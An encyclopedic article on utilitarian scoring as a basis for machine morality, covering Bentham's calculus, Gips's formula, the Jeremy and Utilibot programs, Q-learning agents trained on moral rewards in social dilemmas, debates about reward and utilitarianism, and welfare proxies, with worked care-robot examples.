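# Utilitarian scoring of actions by artificial agents, and its weaknesses as a basis for machine morality

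## What a utilitarian score is and how the first programs computed it

Utilitarian scoring is a way for an artificial agent to choose between actions on moral grounds. For each possible action, the agent estimates how much better or worse off each person would be, adds the estimates into one number, and takes the action with the highest number. The method comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. It has attracted computer scientists since the early 1990s because it turns a moral question into a sum. It is less clear whether the method is an acceptable morality for a machine, since the action with the highest number sometimes involves cheating somebody, and the agent needs a source for its estimates.

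An *artificial moral agent* is a program or robot that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses actions. A lift door that reopens when it touches a hand doesn't qualify, because an engineer designed it to be safe and the lift itself doesn't weigh injury against delay. A scoring agent weighs such effects by giving each action a *utilitarian score*, which is the expected total change in *welfare* over everyone affected. Welfare means how well a being's life or experience goes for that being.

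### The theory behind the number

That definition contains three claims. The first is that an action is right or wrong only because of its results. The second is that welfare is the only result that counts, so a smashed vase matters only if somebody is worse off without it. The third is that welfare adds up across people, with everyone counted equally. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls the first two claims consequentialism and welfarism, and splits the third into impartiality and aggregation. Together they imply that improving five lives by some amount is exactly five times as good as improving one life by that amount.

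The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classical theory more finely, into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can consistently hold some and reject others. Each claim is therefore a design decision for a builder. For example, the first programs adopted hedonism, the claim that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. A builder could instead score the satisfaction of people's preferences and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

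On the encyclopedia's account, the classical utilitarians judged an act by its actual consequences, which no agent knows in advance. Scoring programs therefore depart from the classical theory and use expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. By this rule, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives beats a 50% chance of saving 150, since 100 expected lives are more than 75. *Types of Utilitarianism* also describes a doctor who gives a patient with a chronic runny nose a treatment that has a 1% chance of curing her and a 99% chance of killing her. The treatment happens to work, so the doctor got the best outcome but still made a terrible choice. An engineer would repair a care robot that prescribed this treatment, even if the patient recovered.

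Duty-based ethics, or deontology, rejects the claim that only results count. A *duty* is a requirement, such as keeping a promise, that does not rest only on the results of the act at hand. Utilitarians and deontologists both usually favour keeping promises, but for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for a classical utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, and having promised carries no weight of its own. For a deontologist, the past promise is itself a reason to act. Utilitarians also use familiar moral rules, which *Types of Utilitarianism* treats as guidelines worth following almost always because following them tends to turn out well. Such a guideline gives way when breaking it would clearly have better results, but a duty may still hold in that case.

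### From Bentham's arithmetic to a robot's

The idea of doing ethics by calculation is much older than computers. In Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed in 1780, published in 1789), the value of a pleasure or pain to a single person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and "propinquity", meaning how soon it will come. To judge a whole act, Bentham also considered whether a pleasure will lead to further pleasures, whether it will stay free of later pains, and how many people it will reach. The procedure, which a program could carry out with one loop inside another, is to add up all the pleasures the act would bring one person, subtract all the pains, repeat this for everybody else concerned, and sum the balances.

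At a workshop in 1991 a computer scientist at Boston College asked what a robot would need in order to reason this way. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, lists four components: a way of describing the situation, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting the situation each action would produce, and a method of evaluating that situation. Prediction is extremely hard, Gips grants, but the ethics sits in the evaluation, which has the general form

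Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or goodness that falls to person i, and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. The weights separate the moral theories from one another. An egoist sets the weight for himself to 1 and everyone else's to 0, and an altruist has 0 for himself and something positive for the others. The utilitarian makes all the weights equal. Somebody worried about fairness might raise the weights of people who are badly off, and most of us, Gips suspects, give more to people we know.

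Gips wrote no program and was not especially hopeful about this approach. Gips observes that theories based on consequences look like the most scientific candidates for a robot, but that they face "a tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict individuals' well-being in a way that lets one add the amounts together or even compare them. The formula also doesn't specify whose well-being to count. Gips asks about strangers, fetuses, people in terminal comas, whales and robots. A programmer has to decide which of them to include before the program can compute the sum.

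### Jeremy

The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote the program and called it Jeremy. Machine Ethics, the Andersons' project site, dates it to a workshop in 2004. Anderson and Anderson (2011) recall in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* that they began with utilitarianism to show that a program could compute the correct action in a moral dilemma from a well-known theory. A theory whose founder had described it as "moral arithmetic" was ideal for this purpose. Most people at the time regarded the idea of running ethics on a computer as science fiction, according to Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Moral Machines*, a published conversation about the project. The Andersons soon gave up utilitarianism and turned to systems built on several duties.

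Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe how Jeremy works. The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then picks one of five phrases for how the action would feel to that person and one of three for how likely that feeling is. Jeremy turns the phrases into numbers:

| Effect on the person | Value | Likelihood | Value |
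|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

The user repeats this for each person and each action. Jeremy then multiplies each person's two numbers together, adds the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays all of them, because they are equally correct under the theory. A human decides whether to take the advice, so Jeremy is only the scoring part of an artificial moral agent.

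Suppose the program runs on a care robot in a residential home. The robot has one dose of a painkiller left until the next delivery, and it has promised the dose to resident A, who is in severe pain. Residents B, C and D have milder pain, and splitting the dose among them would ease it for all three. The robot can KEEP the promise or SHARE the dose among B, C and D. If it shares, A goes without and feels worse than on an ordinary untreated afternoon, because A was counting on relief.

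If a user enters this case into Jeremy and marks every effect "very likely" (0.8), KEEP scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, because it is very pleasurable for A and makes no difference to the others. SHARE is somewhat pleasurable for B, C and D, at 0.8 each, and somewhat displeasurable for A, at −0.8, so it scores 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. The scores are tied, so by Jeremy's calculation the robot may do either.

The tie comes from something Jeremy leaves out. Of Bentham's seven considerations it keeps only intensity, certainty and the number of people, so ten minutes of relief count for as much as ten hours. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, acknowledge that the theory probably needs a scale for duration as well as intensity, and by 2007 they had put duration into the formula:

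total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

As before, the program adds up the effects of each action on everyone affected and picks the action with the largest total. Suppose a full dose would relieve A's pain for four hours, a third of a dose each would relieve the milder pain of B, C and D for five hours, and A's distress at being let down would last four hours. Suppose also that each of these effects has a probability of 0.9.

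| Action | Resident | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | A | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| KEEP | B, C and D | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| **KEEP, total** | | | | | **7.2** |
| SHARE | A | −1 | 4 | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| SHARE | B | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| SHARE | C | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| SHARE | D | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| **SHARE, total** | | | | | **9.9** |

SHARE scores 2.7 higher, so a robot that acts on the score breaks its promise. The promise affects the calculation only through A's four hours of distress, because the table has no row for the promise itself.

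The robot compares total gains and losses rather than counting how many residents prefer each option. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" obscures this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because a few people can lose more than many people gain. If the split dose lasted three hours instead of five, B, C and D would get 2.7 each and SHARE would total 4.5. The robot would then keep its promise to A, even though three of the four residents would prefer SHARE.

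The formula also rests on some assumptions. Multiplying intensity by duration makes one hour of strong relief worth exactly two hours of mild relief. Each person gets one line per action, with one intensity and one probability, so the remaining 0.1 in the table stands for no change. This is a special case of expected value, and sometimes an inadequate one. The runny-nose treatment has two outcomes that matter, cure and death, and a single line can hold only one of them. A careful user could get around this by entering the patient twice. A better program would sum over every possible outcome for every person, but it would need more numbers.

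### What the programmers claimed for the machine

Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of a program like Jeremy might follow the theory better than people do. It would do the arithmetic strictly, while people only estimate, and it could be impartial and consider all the possible actions. The Andersons later explained that human beings favour themselves and those near to them, and rarely consider everything they could do. They also argued that a machine could be faster, which would help presidents and heads of large corporations, whose decisions affect so many people that working out the sum could take a very long time. They conclude that machines can follow the theory at least as well as human beings can, "given the same data that human beings would need".

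Much depends on that condition. The claim about arithmetic is the safest, though it is a modest one for problems of this size, since anyone can check the table above by hand. The arithmetic is also exact only in a limited sense, because Jeremy always multiplies 2 × 0.8 correctly, but the 2 comes from someone's choice of the word "very".

The sum is impartial in that Jeremy has no field for entering that one resident is the user's mother and should count double. But the user also supplies the estimates, so the residents are treated equally only if those estimates are impartial. A user who cares most about A can describe A's distress as "very" displeasurable where a stranger would have chosen "somewhat". In the dose example, that one word changes A's −3.6 to −7.2 and lowers SHARE's total to 6.3, so KEEP becomes the higher-scoring action.

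Jeremy scores only the actions its user types in, so the claim about considering more options applies to the ideal version, not to Jeremy. The Andersons imagined an adviser that would prompt its user to think of more alternatives. That might well help, but the user would still have to think of them. A thoughtful carer with the last dose might ask A whether A would mind waiting, or ring the pharmacy. Neither option is in the table, and scoring KEEP and SHARE cannot produce them.

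A utilitarian can fairly reply that people have the same problems. They also guess at how others will feel, bias the guess towards their friends and overlook options. They make more mistakes in the arithmetic too, so the machine does slightly better overall. But this comparison assumes that a person is there to supply the machine's inputs, which is reasonable for a program that gives advice and much less so for a robot working alone at night.

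### What somebody had to supply by hand

The Andersons treated gathering information as a separate problem from computing the right action. Anderson and colleagues give this as one reason for starting with advisers, since an adviser can ask a human being for the data. The division is sensible, but it leaves nearly everything that could change the answer outside the program. For the dose, a builder or user has to provide four kinds of input.

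The result depends on the list of people, the list of actions and the estimates. If D is left off the list of people, perhaps because D is asleep and nobody thought to ask, SHARE drops to 5.4 and KEEP wins. The list of actions has the gaps just described. The estimates for one dose of painkiller take 24 entries (four residents, two actions and three quantities), though several may be zero. Changing some of these estimates changes which action wins. If the chance that a third of a dose works is 0.7 instead of 0.9, SHARE falls to 6.9 and loses. If "very pleasurable" is worth 3 instead of 2, KEEP rises to 10.8 and wins. Utilitarianism doesn't determine whether strong relief is two or three times as good as mild relief, so somebody had to pick the scale.

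The remaining item, which is easy to overlook, is the baseline, the state of affairs from which the program measures each change. The table measures everyone against an ordinary afternoon without the dose. A builder could instead measure A against the afternoon A was promised. KEEP then scores 0 for A, since it delivers what A expected, and SHARE scores −10.8, which is the 7.2 of lost relief plus the 3.6 of distress. SHARE now totals 13.5 − 10.8 = 2.7 against 0 for KEEP, and it wins by the same margin as before. Changing one person's baseline always adds the same constant to that person's number under every action, so the constant cancels when the program compares totals. Mixing baselines, however, can change the result. If a builder counts A's 7.2 of relief in KEEP's score and also subtracts the loss of that relief from SHARE's, the relief is counted twice. The totals become 7.2 for KEEP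 and 2.7 for SHARE, so the double counting makes the robot choose KEEP.

Jeremy was not the only early attempt. A 2005 symposium included a paper on the Andersons' programs and another on the Utilibot, a utilitarian household robot (AAAI, 2005). *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) shows what supplying the numbers would involve for a machine that has to act. It sketches a robot that mops floors, makes tea and watches over its owner's health. Jeremy relies on a user to enter estimates such as "somewhat likely", but the Utilibot would use networks of causes and effects with a probability on each link, such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure, or of a fall given a wet floor. These probabilities would come from experts, case studies and published statistics. The owner would wear a monitor, and the robot would set a baseline from a short period of monitoring and revise the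 probabilities as new readings came in. A planner would then pick the course of action with the highest expected utility across a sequence of decisions, whereas Jeremy scores only one decision at a time.

This is a serious answer to the question of where probabilities come from, but the values are harder to justify. Cloos proposes a scale from −1000, for death, to +1000, for optimal vital signs, and argues that it avoids arbitrariness because the healthy range of a vital sign is a fact about the human species. The ends of the scale may be secure, but the points between them are not. Cloos suggests that a body temperature of 104°F might receive −800. An agent that maximises expected utility would then rate the certainty of that fever as exactly as bad as a gamble with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect vital signs, because 0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 is also −800. Hardly anybody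 with a fever would agree to that gamble. The figure was only an illustration, and a builder could choose a better one. But every figure on such a scale commits the robot to some trade of this kind, and the builder cannot learn which trades are acceptable by measuring temperature.

Cloos presented the Utilibot only as a design. Its first version would look after one person, so it would not need to add utility across people. A second person would enter the calculation only in version 3.0.

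Engineers later built part of what Gips had asked for. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) describes a robot with a "Consequence Engine", an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings that predicts, in real time, the results of its own actions and those of others nearby. With such a simulation, a person no longer has to enter the consequences by hand. Someone still has to decide how much each predicted outcome is worth, unless the agent learns this through reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on rewards. According to *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), this technique implicitly introduces a crude form of utilitarianism.

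## Learning the score from feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number in return, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring larger numbers. Jeremy needed a user to say how likely each effect was, and the Utilibot would have needed medical statistics. A learning agent can instead take the same action many times and average the results. Suppose the care robot gave A a full dose on many afternoons. About nine times in ten, A would get four hours of strong relief, worth 2 × 4 = 8, and otherwise nothing. The average would settle near 7.2, the score for KEEP in the earlier table. The robot could learn this average without being given the probability of 0.9, but someone would still have to supply the value of 8 or find a signal that measured it.

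A *state* is the agent's description of its current situation, such as "one dose left, and A has my promise". An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after acting, and training pushes the agent to collect as much reward as it can over time. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

*Q-learning* is a simple way to find a good policy. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry, written Q(s, a), estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

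Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, a | the state the agent was in and the action it took |
| R | the reward that followed |
| s′ | the state the agent is in now |
| max Q(s′, a′) | the largest entry for the new state, over all the actions a′ available there |
| γ (gamma) | the discount factor, which shrinks rewards that come later |
| α (alpha) | the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate |

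The bracket holds the difference between the latest evidence and the old estimate. Suppose every entry starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 6. The new entry is

0 + 0.01 × (6 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.06

The entry has moved one hundredth of the way from 0 to 6. If the same action keeps leading back to the same state with the same reward, the next correction, which also includes a little expected future reward, brings the entry to just under 0.12. After 1,000 corrections it is about 38, and it eventually levels off at 60, the discounted value of receiving 6 at every step forever.

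Q-learning doesn't use the means of prediction that Gips thought an ethical robot would need. Its table records only how much reward has tended to follow each action, not what will happen to anybody. This makes the method easy to apply where prediction is hard, but the agent can explain its choice of KEEP only by reporting that one entry was larger than another, not by saying that A would otherwise lie awake.

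### Agents trained on moral rewards

The reward can be any number a program can compute, including one based on a moral theory. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning agents on several such rewards and paired them to see how they would treat one another. In each round, the two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. The payoffs come from three classic games. The table below lists the agent's own payoff first, then its partner's, then the total.

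| Choices | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Both defect | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

A self-interested player can defect out of greed, because defecting against a cooperator may yield more than cooperating, or out of fear, because cooperating with a defector may yield less than defecting too. The Volunteer's Dilemma involves only greed, the Stag Hunt only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma both.

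The state consisted of the two moves from the previous round. That gives four states and two actions, so each agent had to learn a table of just eight entries. The learning rate, the discount factor and the starting values were the ones in the worked update above. Agents began by moving entirely at random, so that they would try everything, and the share of random moves then fell steadily to zero. Every pairing played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times from different random starts. The six kinds of agent differed only in their reward:

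| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | its own payoff plus its partner's |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum |
| Mixed | half equality and half kindness, with kindness rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 |

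The last three stand for virtue ethics, the family of theories that starts from good traits of character.

The utilitarian agent should learn to cooperate, because the payoff table shows that cooperation brings it the larger reward in every game, whatever its partner does in that round. If the partner cooperates, switching from defection to cooperation raises the total payoff by 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 5 in the Stag Hunt. If the partner defects, the same switch raises the total by 1, 5 and 1 respectively. Once trained, the utilitarian agent never defected against any partner in any of the games.

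This made the utilitarian agent easy to exploit. When it cooperates with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than defecting too, the total payoff rises from 4 to 5, but its own payoff falls from 2 to 1 while its partner's rises from 2 to 4. The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone, and it exploited the utilitarian agent in 100% of runs.

A utilitarian can defend this outcome because the players' combined score is 5 per round, compared with 4 if both defected, and utilitarianism counts only the total. But a better policy might have raised the total to 6. A player using tit for tat cooperates after its partner cooperates and defects after its partner defects. Against this policy, a selfish player with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a discounted total of 30 by always cooperating and only 22 by always defecting. If the selfish player learned this, both players would end up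 cooperating, for a total of 6 per round. The utilitarian learner is unlikely to discover tit for tat, because each round in which it punishes a defector immediately lowers its reward from 5 to 4. Any benefit depends on the partner slowly changing its habits, which the learner can't detect from a state that records only the last round. So some of the exploitation comes from short-sighted learning rather than from utilitarianism itself.

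Exploitation was less common in the other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, selfish partners exploited the agents that always cooperated in a little over half the runs, and both sides cooperated in more than 40%. In the Stag Hunt, the selfish agent cooperated with them in over 55% of runs and exploited them in at most 43%. These figures partly reflect imperfect learning, since a selfish player in the Stag Hunt whose partner always cooperates gets 5 by cooperating and only 4 by defecting. The random moves at the start may explain the mixed results. Against a partner that moves at random, a selfish player in either game earns an average of 3 whether it cooperates or defects, so chance could lead a run to either outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against such a partner earns an average of 3 and cooperating earns 2, so even the early rounds favour defection.

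### The duty-based agents did just as well

The deontological agent's reward doesn't include anyone's payoff, yet the agent reached the same totals as the utilitarian agent in all three games, as did the kindness and mixed agents. All of them also did equally well on the two other outcomes that Tennant and colleagues measured, the equality of the payoffs and the payoff of the worse-off player. Selfish partners exploited them all in 100% of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, just as they exploited the utilitarian agent.

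This is limited evidence for duties, because in these games the cooperative act always produces the larger total and never breaks the agent's duty. Since the same act is right under both theories, the results can't show which theory is the better guide when they disagree. The results do show that an agent can produce a lot of welfare without counting it, at least where somebody has chosen the duty well.

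The exploitation of the deontological agent is also less informative than that of the utilitarian agent. The deontological agent's duty is not to defect on a partner who has just cooperated. The duty doesn't cover a partner who has just defected, so in that case the reward is 0 for either move. Under the update rule, the entries for both moves also stay at exactly 0, because the agent can always avoid future penalties by cooperating. The agent cooperated with a persistent defector even though its reward gave it no reason to, probably because the program happens to choose cooperation when two entries tie. If a programmer reversed that choice, the agent would play tit for tat without ever breaking its duty. The same change would not make the utilitarian agent retaliate, because its reward penalises every defection.

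Among the moral agents, only the equality agent protected itself against the selfish one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the two defected on each other in every run. This is unsurprising, because the agent is rewarded for equality, and payoffs of 2 and 2 are as equal as 3 and 3. The same feature hindered its cooperation with other moral agents. Two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. When the researchers extended the training, it slowly learned to cooperate with them.

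A care robot in a residential home would face far more situations than a table of eight entries can cover. Random moves do no harm in a game played for points, but a robot that tried random doses would hurt people while it learned. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) note in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that such learners need a lot of experience even in simple environments. Developers usually deal with this by training them in simulation first, but a simulated social world rich enough for moral questions may be very difficult to define. The paper also describes larger systems that replace the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for states it has never encountered, and language models trained on the same kinds of moral reward.

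### What discounting does to later welfare

The discount factor looks like a technical setting, but in a utilitarian agent it is a moral one. The agent is maximising

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.9, each further step of delay removes a tenth of a reward's remaining weight. After twenty extra steps the weight is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the agent treats eight units of welfare at that distance as worth slightly less than one unit now.

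Engineers have a good reason to discount future rewards. If a task has no end, a reward of 5 at every step and a reward of 6 at every step both add up to infinity, so the agent can't tell from the sums which is better. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sums are 50 and 60. Any factor below 1 also gives finite sums, but utilitarianism gives no reason to choose 0.9.

Suppose the care robot can help a resident through a stretching exercise that causes 2 units of pain now and brings 10 units of relief twenty steps later. The exercise raises total welfare by 8, but a robot with a discount factor γ of 0.9 values the relief at only 1.2, scores the exercise at −0.8 and skips it. The score also depends on how long a step lasts. Relief tomorrow keeps 90% of its weight if the robot takes one step per day, but only about 8% if it takes one per hour. An engineer who speeds up the robot's decision cycle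 and leaves γ unchanged greatly reduces the weight given to tomorrow's welfare, probably without meaning to.

Many utilitarians reject this kind of discounting because they count everyone's welfare equally, and when a person lives seems no more relevant than where. Sidgwick argued that the date at which somebody exists can't affect the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view. An hour of pain is just as bad in March as in February. Bentham's calculation, however, took account of how soon a pleasure would come. But much of the ordinary case for preferring sooner benefits is about uncertainty. A resident may die or recover before the relief arrives, so an agent that uses expected value should give the relief less weight. The reduction should match the actual risk, which differs between a frail resident and a healthy one, whereas γ shrinks every later reward at the same rate.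 If the rewards the agent learns from already reflect the risk, γ reduces them a second time.

A builder can reduce the problem by setting γ to 1 in a task with a definite end, such as a single night shift, or close to 1 in an endless task. At 0.999, a reward twenty steps later keeps 98% of its weight. Learning is usually slower as a result, because many more distant events affect each estimate. In the three games above, the choice of γ hardly matters to the utilitarian agent, because cooperation raises the total at once. Even an agent with γ at 0, which ignores the future, would learn to cooperate. The games therefore can't show how a discounting utilitarian would behave where the benefits come late, as they do in education, rehabilitation and preventive medicine.

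### Roff's claim that reward maximisers are utilitarians

The policy researcher Heather Roff argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that all reinforcement learners are utilitarians of a sort. In her view, an agent that relies on reinforcement learning reasons "through an act utilitarian morality", specifically a hedonistic one. Act utilitarianism judges each act separately by how much good it produces.

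Roff mainly argues that utilitarianism and reinforcement learning have the same structure. A utilitarian and a reinforcement learner both choose the act they estimate will bring the most of something in the future. Both also need a signal that isn't itself moral, since defining the good as "whatever is good" would be circular. The utilitarian uses pleasure and pain, and the learner uses reward. Roff adds that the mathematics behind reinforcement learning draws on expected utility theory, whose notion of utility goes back to Bentham. Neither approach makes clear how far ahead an agent should look.

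Reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism only in part. Both involve maximising something, but a utilitarian must maximise everybody's welfare, counted equally, while a reinforcement learner maximises whatever number its builder sends it. In the experiments by Tennant and colleagues, the ordinary reinforcement learner was selfish, and the researchers had to add the partner's payoff to the reward to get a utilitarian agent. If reward were the agent's own pleasure, an agent that maximised it would be an egoist, which Roff agrees is not the same as a utilitarian.

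The deontological agent is a clearer counterexample. Its reward depends on how its act relates to something its partner has already done, and no payoff enters into it. The same contrast appears if two copies of the care robot learn what to do with the last dose. One copy's reward is the total change in welfare. The other's is −5 for breaking a promise and 0 otherwise. If each treats the choice as the end of the task, so that no later rewards matter, their entries settle at these values:

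| Reward | KEEP | SHARE | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 7.2 | 9.9 | SHARE |
| Promise-breaking penalty only | 0 | −5 | KEEP |

Both robots use the same update rule and both maximise reward, yet only one breaks its promise to A.

Actual research is similarly varied. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed studies that used reinforcement learning to produce ethical behaviour, and classed about equal numbers as deontological and consequentialist. In a further group, agents learned from the values of human experts. The review counts a system as deontological if its designers wrote down social norms and trained the agent to maximise a reward based on them. Roff would presumably dispute that label, so the count can't settle the argument, but it shows that researchers routinely include things other than welfare in the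 reward.

Roff could answer that the promise-keeping robot is still a consequentialist that regards broken promises as the bad consequence, but this answer would apply to any behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a builder can make any fixed policy that depends only on the current state the best one by giving a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it. A robot that always obeys the ward sister and a robot that always hides the medicine would both count as maximisers. If both are utilitarians, we cannot tell how an agent will treat people from knowing that it is utilitarian.

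*Expected Utilitarianism* partly concedes the point by describing reward design as "a normative choice". Its more modest warning about language is more convincing. Engineers' terms such as "value functions" and "utility" can make a high number sound like a moral achievement, when it only measures whatever the builder decided to count.

### What a single reward cannot express

Another part of Roff's worry also holds. The promise-keeping robot isn't a utilitarian, but it still treats its duty as a quantity to maximise, which fits some ideas of duty badly. Suppose it could break one promise now and thereby avoid breaking one at each of the next two steps. Breaking the promise now carries a penalty of 5, while the later breaches would carry a discounted penalty of 4.5 + 4.05 = 8.55, so the robot breaks it. Many deontologists would object that A's claim on the robot doesn't lapse because the robot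 expects to let down two other people later. Discounting also has the odd effect of shrinking the penalty for a breach put off for twenty steps to about 0.6.

There is now an exact account of what a reward can represent. The *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify when this is true, rather than simply to defend or reject it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible courses of events, including uncertain ones. A reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

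- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Continuity:** if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two options doesn't change which is better.

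The fifth condition introduces the discount factor, which sets how much the difference between two outcomes shrinks when both come one step later.

None of these conditions mentions welfare. The preferences in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also apply to whole histories, not only end results, so a goal can count a broken promise as bad in itself. In practice, the state has to include the relevant history. The deontological agent could learn its duty only because its state recorded the partner's last move. If the care robot's state lists the residents' pain levels but not its promises, a reward that depends only on the state and the action can't penalise it for breaking one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the range of possible designs becomes much richer without the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant.

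Continuity rules out an absolute duty. Suppose it is best if a robot keeps its promise and B gets a biscuit, second best if the robot only keeps its promise, and worst if it breaks its promise. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. A biscuit must therefore justify some chance of a broken promise, perhaps one in a billion. If someone thinks a biscuit could never justify such a risk, no ordinary reward can represent their preference. A builder can make the acceptable risk tiny by setting an enormous penalty for breaking the promise, but cannot make it zero.

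Completeness rules out the moral view that some options can't be compared. A carer might think this about keeping faith with A and easing the pain of three other people. If the carer thought the two were equally good, adding a biscuit to one side would make that side better, but the carer may feel that the biscuit settles nothing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes down a reward function has to give up both incomparable goals and incommensurable ones, which share no common measure. A robot trained on a single reward will treat KEEP as better than SHARE, worse than it, or exactly as good.

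## Whether the feedback measures welfare

To learn that KEEP is worth 7.2, the care robot needs a way to tell how much better A feels. It can record that A pressed a smiling face on a screen, stopped groaning, or slept through the afternoon. Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for welfare, which nobody can observe directly. Training pushes the robot to raise the proxy, which benefits A only to the extent that A's welfare rises with it.

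### What each signal takes welfare to be

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits to Derek Parfit. Hedonism, which the first programs adopted, bases welfare on pleasure. Desire theorists hold that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils their desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as health or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. A builder who picks a feedback signal also picks one of these theories, often without noticing.

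| Signal | What it records | Theory it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in a game | Points awarded under the rules | Whichever one the designer says the points stand for |
| Rating of the agent | Whether a person approves of what the agent just did | Satisfied preference |
| Self-report of pain or mood | A feeling, as the person describes it | Pleasure |
| Self-report of satisfaction with life | The person's verdict on their own life | Satisfied preference |
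| Facial expression | Outward signs of a feeling | Pleasure |
| Temperature, blood pressure | The state of the body | Objective goods (health) |
| Learned model of human judgement | A prediction of which answer a rater would prefer | Satisfied preference (the rater's) |
| Count of deaths, injuries or delays | Events in the world | Objective goods |

The two kinds of self-report measure different things because their questions are worded differently. People answering "How bad is the pain?" report a feeling, while people answering "How satisfied are you with your life?" judge whether their life matches what they want from it. Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that theories of welfare based on life satisfaction are a type of desire theory.

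Ratings are a narrow measure of welfare even on a desire theory, because a thumbs-up reflects a person's reaction to the agent's last action, not what they want over a whole life. A learned model of human judgement is an even less direct measure, since the raters it imitates may be paid strangers with nothing at stake.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that a machine should aim to satisfy preferences, partly because pleasure probably can't be defined for every kind of being without falling back on preferences. Aiming at preferences also offers some protection against disaster, because a machine that satisfies them won't create a world that nobody wants. The essay concedes that someone still has to define what a being's preferences are. A builder who uses ratings takes a shortcut by treating them as that definition.

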